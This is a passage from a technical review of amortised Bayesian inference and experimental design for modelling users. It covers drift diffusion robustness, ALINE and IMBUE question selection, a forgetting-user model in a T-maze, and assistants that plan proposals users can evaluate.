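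Wu and colleagues, who are not part of Kaski's group, used the drift diffusion model of quick decisions between two answers. Evidence builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries separated by a distance a. A larger a represents a more cautious person. The response time also includes a fixed period for seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. The model's likelihood is known, so the researchers could compare their network with a standard, slower method of Bayesian inference. On clean simulated data the two were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.113 and 0.115 for v. The 2023 paper lacks this kind of check, although the drift diffusion model is much simpler than the model in that paper.

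One very fast guess among 200 responses was enough to make the network underestimate the fixed period and overestimate the person's caution. This may not be a fault in the network. In a simpler test, estimating the average of a bell curve, it reacted to an outlier exactly as the correct Bayesian calculation did, because both were based on a model that didn't allow for stray observations.

To remedy this, Wu and colleagues included such observations in training, replacing about 10% of the simulated responses with random answers and drawing their times from a distribution with many extreme values. The new network gave reasonable estimates until about 25% of the responses in one condition were stray. But on clean data it was about 12% to 24% less accurate than the original, depending on the parameter, and its estimates were less certain. Performance fell similarly in the 2023 test when the model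 was trained on noisy behaviour and tested on clean users. Developers have to judge how erratic real users will be, because protection against stray actions makes the model worse for people who behave as simulated.

Wu and colleagues also tested both networks on recordings of three people judging whether images were bright or dark. There were about 4,000 trials for each of two instructions, to be fast or to be accurate. People told to be fast should be less cautious. The network trained with stray responses detected this pattern whether or not the researchers had removed unusually fast responses from the recordings, while the original network failed to detect it when those responses were left in.

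## Choosing what to observe, inferring memory limits and planning help, 2024 to 2026

The interviews that De Peuter and colleagues simulated in 2024 took about 48 minutes of computing per question, far too long for a conversation. Kaski's group has since trained networks that choose the next question almost instantly. In separate work, the group has modelled a user who forgets and built an assistant that takes into account whether the user can judge its suggestions.

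### Networks that choose the next question

Bayesian experimental design ranks possible questions by how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about θ. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H, and the expected information gain of a question x is

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | x, y)]

where the average is over the possible answers y. In the earlier example with two equally likely types of menu user, the uncertainty about the type starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0.81 bits if the user looks at the next item and to 0.54 bits if the user jumps elsewhere. The first outcome has probability 0.6, so watching one look should gain 1 − (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54), or about 0.30 bits.

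Doing this for every question and possible answer takes a lot of computation, because each combination has its own posterior. It also looks only one question ahead. Amortised experimental design avoids both problems by training a network on many simulated experiments. The trained network then picks each question in a single pass.

Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, argued that information about θ is the wrong goal when the answers will inform a decision. If every plausible diagnosis calls for the same treatment, a test that tells them apart is useless to the doctor. They therefore valued a question by how much its answer improves the best available decision:

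gain = max_a E[u(a) | D, x, y] − max_a E[u(a) | D]

where u(a) is the utility of decision a. Their network has two outputs. One predicts the answers to possible questions, and the other chooses what to ask. Reinforcement learning rewards the choices for later gains as well as immediate ones. In a synthetic medical task with four possible treatments, the network led to the right decision significantly more often than five methods without amortisation. It assumes that its model of the world is correct and that the number of questions is fixed in advance.

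The next system, which Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ALINE*, also estimates named parameters, and the researcher can tell it which ones matter. Its reward after each answer is

R_t = log q(θ | D_t) − log q(θ | D_{t−1})

where q is the network's own estimate of the posterior and θ is the true value for the simulated person. A question earns a reward if its answer makes the network give more probability to the truth. The network therefore has to make reasonable estimates before it can learn to ask good questions, so training starts with random questions.

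The researchers tested ALINE on the standard problems of locating two hidden signal sources and inferring a shopper's preferences from comparisons between baskets of goods. The table gives a lower bound on the information gained, where higher is better. If a cell has two times, the first is for the sources and the second is for the shopper.

| Method | Sources | Shopper | Training (hours) | Time in use (seconds) |
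|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 5.17 | 9.05 | none | – |
| VPCE (not amortised) | 5.25 | 9.40 | none | 147; 789 |
| DAD | 7.33 | 10.77 | 7; 14 | 0.0001 |
| RL-BOED | 7.70 | 14.60 | 63; 67 | 0.0003; 0.0004 |
| ALINE | 8.91 | 14.37 | 21; 13 | 0.03; 0.04 |

ALINE did best on the first problem and came close to the best on the second with a fifth of the training time. DAD and RL-BOED are faster in use, but they only choose questions, so another program must do the inference.

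A third test, closer to user modelling, simulated a person reporting whether they notice stimuli of varying strength. Four parameters describe the person: the threshold of perception, how sharply detection improves around it, and the rates of lucky guesses and careless lapses. When asked to estimate the threshold and sharpness, ALINE chose stimuli near the estimated threshold. When asked for the guess and lapse rates, it chose very strong or very weak stimuli, where a wrong answer probably has nothing to do with perception. ALINE was ten times faster than Psi-marginal, an established method that can also target chosen parameters, and its estimates were about as good.

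ALINE estimates each parameter separately, so it cannot represent links between them, for example that a person has either poor memory or slow reading but probably not both. Like the 2023 surrogate, it is also limited by a prior that is fixed during training.

### Adding knowledge after training

Researchers often learn about the participants after the network has been trained, from a pilot study or earlier participants. ALINE has no input for such knowledge. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*. Their system, IMBUE, accepts the records of earlier participants and a histogram of plausible values for each parameter. A separate network compresses each record into a single vector.

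This knowledge may be wrong for the current person, so IMBUE includes a filter. After each answer, the filter compares each histogram and earlier record with the answers so far and assigns each a reliability score between 0 and 1. IMBUE ignores anything that scores 0.5 or less, but may use it again if later answers support it. The filter is trained on simulated cases, in which the researchers know the true parameters and can label each piece of knowledge as reliable or not. In training, about 30% of the earlier participants are unrelated to the current one.

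Zhao and colleagues tested the system on the shopping problem with data from five earlier participants, using the same measure of information as before.

| Method | No earlier data | Five similar people | Five unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALINE with the data simply added | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| ALINE retrained with such data | 13.19 | 13.52 | 12.23 |
| IMBUE without the filter | 13.39 | 13.99 | 12.97 |
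| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

Data from similar people improves IMBUE's results, and data from unrelated people hurts them only a little. Most of this comes from the training and the new input. The filter adds 0.17 when the people are unrelated, which is about the same as the margin of error. RL-BOED scored 14.34 in the same experiment without any earlier data, so choosing better questions helped more here than having data from similar people.

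The similar people also closely matched the current person, because their parameters were small random variations on that person's. When Zhao and colleagues used participants who were only partly relevant, as real participants often will be, IMBUE scored 13.23, no better than it did without earlier data.

Data from similar people helps most early on, when an assistant has little data on its user. In the perception task, it reduced the error from the second of 30 questions onwards, and the advantage shrank towards the end. But the filter is least reliable in the first few rounds. Before the first answer it has nothing to compare, so IMBUE asks its first question without any outside knowledge.

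IMBUE can take a new prior but not a new cognitive model. In *CogFormer* (2026), Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, who are not part of Kaski's group, note that psychologists constantly revise their models and that each revision normally means training a new network. Their second version, in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), covers 14.6 billion variants of three families of decision models with one network, trained in about a day on a single graphics processor. Its errors were slightly larger than those of networks trained for one variant (0.054 against 0.046 for the drift diffusion model, on a normalised scale). It also reproduced the main patterns in three sets of human data. Adding a fourth family took further training, and errors on that family remained clearly larger than those of dedicated networks (0.134 against 0.076). All these models describe single quick decisions and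 take little computation to simulate. Covering many variants of a simulator like menu search would take far more computation, because each simulated user must first learn a strategy.

### A user who forgets

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) returned to a named parameter after the latent code of 2023, whose numbers have no fixed meaning. The parameter, θ, is the rate at which a user forgets. The user acts sensibly on what they remember, but that memory may be wrong. For example, someone who has forgotten where they put their phone will search in places that look absurd to anyone who saw them put it down.

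In the model, the user's memory h̃ is a copy of everything they have seen and done, and parts of it can change at every step. The user's belief about the state of the world is what Bayes' rule gives for this altered record:

b̃_t = p(s_t | h̃_t)

This belief has to be recomputed from the whole memory each time, whereas an ordinary Bayesian belief needs updating only with the latest observation. The difference arises because losing an old observation changes what the user should conclude from the rest. The user then chooses, with some randomness, the actions that look best given b̃_t and their own forgetting rate.

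The test was a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a corridor, can look in a room at the bottom to see an object, and must then walk to the arm of the T that holds the same object. At each step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. If the user looks on three successive steps, the chance that at least one sighting survives until three steps after the last look is 0.37. Staying in the room is therefore worthwhile, and simulated users with θ = 0.4 learned to do it. Those with θ = 0.7 sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. Those with θ = 1 guessed without visiting the room, which is the best they can do.

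An assistant watching from outside has to infer both the forgetting rate and what the user currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues used nested particle filtering, which keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each rate, a set of possible memories. After every action, the program lets each possible memory decay at its candidate rate, computes the resulting belief, and checks how probable the action would be under that belief. It then updates the weight w_i of each rate θ_i:

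w_i ← w_i · Σ_j v_ij π(a | b̃_ij, θ_i)

where v_ij is the weight of the j-th memory under that rate, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If the user turns back towards the room, for example, the program raises the weight of high forgetting rates and, within each rate, of memories in which the object is missing.

The simulated users had forgetting rates from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. The average error in the estimated rate had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. An error this small, with rates 0.1 apart, means the program nearly always found the right one. This took several attempts at the maze, because users with similar rates often behave alike. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the program had trouble distinguishing 0.4 from 0.6.

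Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of something they had seen, or recommend a move, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It rarely interrupted users with rates up to 0.3. From 0.4 to 0.8 it gave many more reminders and recommendations, often just before the final turn. From 0.9 upwards it relied more on recommendations, since these users would forget a reminder immediately. A model that only predicted the next action could not easily have distinguished users who could use a reminder from those who would forget it. The paper does not report how much the users' results improved.

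The error was also small partly because the test was easy. The users were simulated, and the program interpreted their behaviour with the same model that had produced it. The program was also given the rules of the maze. A real person who turns back might be curious or distracted, but this program could attribute turning back only to forgetting or chance. The users' reactions to help were also assumed. They always believed a reminder, and followed a recommended move only when they were unsure what to do.

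The method also needs a policy computed in advance for each of the 11 forgetting rates. Adding a second mental limit at the same resolution would increase the number of policies to 121, and adding a third would increase it to 1,331. A single network that takes the limits as inputs, like the one Moon, Do and colleagues built in 2022, might avoid this growth.

### Suggestions that the user can evaluate

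Even an assistant that knows what the user wants may fail if the user cannot tell that its suggestion is good. A programmer may reject a rewrite of a whole program because checking it would take all day, yet accept a small fix. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = σ( κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the user than the current state, and d is how far it is from that state. The function g converts distance into the burden of checking, ρ sets how heavily this burden weighs on the user, and κ sets how consistently the user acts on the difference. The formula follows from assuming that people have an effortless default response, which leans further towards rejection the larger the change, and depart from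 it only if the gain justifies the effort.

The assistant can learn about ρ from rejections. In the paper's example, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The gain at distance t is t and the burden is t², so the probability of acceptance is σ(t − 0.5t²). Fisher information measures how much one response should reveal about ρ, and here it equals t⁴ · P(accept) · P(reject).

| Distance | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
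|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

Acceptance is most likely at distance 1, but the response there reveals almost nothing because the burden is small for everybody. At distance 2, acceptance and rejection are equally likely. The most informative proposal is just beyond distance 3, where users accept about 17% of proposals. Further out, nearly everybody refuses, so a refusal reveals little. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance is always one where rejection is more likely than acceptance, if the burden eventually outgrows the gain. The result assumes that the user's other parameters are known. In practice, a rejection may also mean that the user dislikes the proposal, so the assistant must consider both explanations.

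Their planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it simulates both possible user responses, updates its beliefs about the user after each, and chooses the best second proposal. They tested it on a map with a short corridor leading to four branches, where the simulated user's goal was the end of one branch and the assistant had five proposals. When the checking cost was high (ρ = 0.30), the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs. The best short-sighted planner, which also learned about the individual user, succeeded in 21.5%, and an oracle given the user's parameters succeeded in 99.0%.

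These figures come from the version of the task where the planner had its largest advantage. When checking was easier (ρ = 0.18), the planner did no better than the best short-sighted one, because users could judge distant proposals well enough. Planning around users' ability to evaluate proposals seems worthwhile only when evaluation is the main obstacle.

A second experiment tested whether looking ahead was enough. The assistant had two proposals and was not told which of two goals the user preferred. It could propose a goal immediately, or first propose a step towards one of them to see how the user reacted. The planner always proposed a step first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. A planner that looked equally far ahead, but did not account for how its beliefs would change, never proposed a step first and succeeded in 55.5%. The benefit to the user was smaller than these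 figures suggest, because the wrong goal was worth 4 and the right one 5.

Again, the users were simulated and followed the formula that the planner used. How to measure distance is also an open question, because a short change to a program can be harder to check than a long one if many other parts depend on it. The planner keeps exact probabilities for a fixed list of possible users, and its computation grows with the square of the number of possible proposals. Zhu and colleagues expect real applications to need approximate inference and either a more scalable search or amortised planning, in which a network learns in advance what to propose.

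*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Peking University, instead trains small language models, some of which also process images, to infer what users want. Each model lists a user's possible goals with probabilities and is rewarded when those goals make the observed actions likely. In a study with 12 people doing household tasks in a virtual home, an assistant using one of these models gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before this training.
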